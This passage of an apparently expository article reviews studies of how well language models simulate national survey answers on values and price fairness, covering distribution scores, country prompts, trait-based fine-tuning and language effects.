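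The percentages overstate the distortion because the measure grows roughly with the square of the differences. Preservation fell to 62 percent on the values questions when Chae and colleagues moved the real distributions 20 percent closer to the average, and rose to between 231 and 254 percent when they made the differences one and a half times as large. By this rough guide, a score of 501 percent corresponds to differences a little more than twice their real size, and 14 percent to differences a little over a third of their real size.

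A model that gives uniform answers within each country can exaggerate or hide differences between countries. In the survey by Snir and colleagues, 45.7 percent of Americans and 67.5 percent of Israelis objected to price increases caused by short supply, a gap of 21.8 percentage points. If a model always gave each country's majority answer, all of its simulated Americans would accept the increase and all of its simulated Israelis would object, a gap of 100 points. Most people in both countries objected to increases caused by higher demand, so the same model would show no difference between the countries in that case.

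This also helps explain how a country prompt could exaggerate differences in one study and fall short of the real positions in the other. Chae and colleagues compare whole distributions, while the values map shows averages. If every simulated person in one country answers 2 and everyone in another answers 3, their distributions don't overlap. But if the real averages are 1.8 and 3.2, the simulated averages are closer together than the real ones.

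A model can score near 100 percent and still make large errors. The small model Gemma 3 4B, given one-line characters, scored 99 percent on the values questions. The largest Qwen model, given detailed profiles, scored 27 percent, but Gemma's answers were nearly four times as far from the real ones. The score also doesn't depend on which countries differ or in which direction, so a model that swapped the American and Israeli answers would score 100 percent.

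The researchers also used the same averaged human distribution as the estimate for every country. On the values questions, its error was 9.3 percent of the models' median error. A researcher who already had human answers from several countries would therefore estimate each country's answers much more accurately by averaging them than by simulating the country with one of these models.

### Training a model on national traits

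A prompt that names a country relies on what the model has already learned about that country. Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra (2026), in *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors*, tried to supply the information through training. They used the Global Preferences Survey, which scores each country on trust, patience, risk taking, altruism, and the tendencies to repay favors and to punish wrongs. For each country, they trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on invented scenarios, each with two possible replies. Whether the country's score for the relevant trait was positive or negative determined which reply they trained the model to prefer.

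The training carried over to new questions about trust. In a test on sixteen countries, with no country named in the prompt, the versions trained on positive trust scores were all more trusting than those trained on negative ones. It remained unclear whether their answers agreed with those of real people in the World Values Survey, and the results for the other traits were mixed. The method also removes some real differences, because two countries with the same pattern of positive and negative scores get identical training even if one is far more trusting than the other.

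Researchers have also run the Global Preferences Survey itself on models, having seven of them play about 70,000 of its original respondents, each described by age, gender, region, country and self-rated ability. Within countries, the simulated and real answers were positively correlated in 85 percent of the combinations of model, country and trait. The share was 99 percent for risk taking but 51 percent for trust, about what chance would produce. It was 85 percent for the willingness to punish unfair treatment and take revenge, the trait closest to the fairness stories. However, a positive correlation can be very weak, and a model can rank individuals partly correctly and still get the country's average wrong. DeepSeek V3 gave every simulated person in Botswana the same score for altruism.

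### Language and nationality

Translating a prompt doesn't specify whose judgments the model should reproduce. A story in Spanish could come from Madrid, Mexico City or Los Angeles. Surveys of people also show that language and fairness judgments are only loosely connected. Canadians in the 1980s and Americans in 2020 judged the same English sentence about a shovel, and their answers may have differed by 20 points. People in Moscow and New York felt much the same about price increases, although they answered in different languages.

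Models' answers do vary with the language of the question. GPT-4's moderate persona judged the shovel price more harshly in translation than in English. An early study, *Can LLMs Mimic Human-Like Mental Accounting and Behavioral Biases?* (Leng, 2024), tested models in English, Chinese, Spanish and French on mental accounting, the way people sort gains and losses into separate accounts instead of adding them up. The models weighed losses more heavily than gains, as people do, only in Spanish and French. In all four languages, they distinguished between immediate and future consumption much as people do.

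Leng's results are now mainly of historical interest because models have changed so much. The difference between languages came from the models and their training text, not from a difference between nations, since English-speaking people do dislike losses more than they value equal gains. The 1986 account of fairness depends on this asymmetry.

The simulated Global Preferences Survey allows a more direct comparison, because GPT-4o mini received the same descriptions of people in local languages and in English, with the country unchanged. For trust, simulated and real answers were positively correlated in 62 of 74 countries with the local languages and in 27 with English. For the willingness to punish unfair treatment, they were positively correlated in 65 countries with the local languages and in 73 with English. Language may not be the only cause of these differences, because a programming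 error in the local-language version rejected answers of 0 and repeated the question until the model gave a different number. Both traits relied on questions where 0 was a possible answer.

The ownership study gave people and models the same Chinese stories, so translation can't explain their disagreements. But using Chinese stories doesn't mean the models will judge them as Chinese people would.

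### What this implies for the 1986 stories

None of these studies compares a model's answers to the 1986 stories with those of national samples, but evidence from general surveys suggests some likely problems. A model whose prompt names no country probably won't represent the world's average opinion. Naming a country may change the model's answers too little, or make all the simulated respondents from that country answer alike. A good match in one country is also weak evidence of a good match in another.

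General surveys can't show which way a model would be wrong about fair prices in a particular country. Attitudes to religion, family and authority determine a country's place on the values map, and these may have little to do with whether people think a price is fair. People in Moscow and New York differed in their attitudes to business but agreed about price increases. The simulations also don't show whether a model distinguishes a price increase that covers a cost from one that exploits demand, because none of their questions involves that distinction.

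The survey by Snir and colleagues would be a good starting point for testing models. It uses the 1986 answer scale, covers two countries and varies the reason for the price increase, and the researchers offer the data on request. If a model matches the survey, it should object more often when answering as Israelis than as Americans. Its objections should also fall when the story blames a lockdown shortage instead of higher demand, by about 11 points in the American role and 15 in the Israeli role. Both samples came from websites, so a random sample in each country would still be necessary to show that the model represents the wider public.
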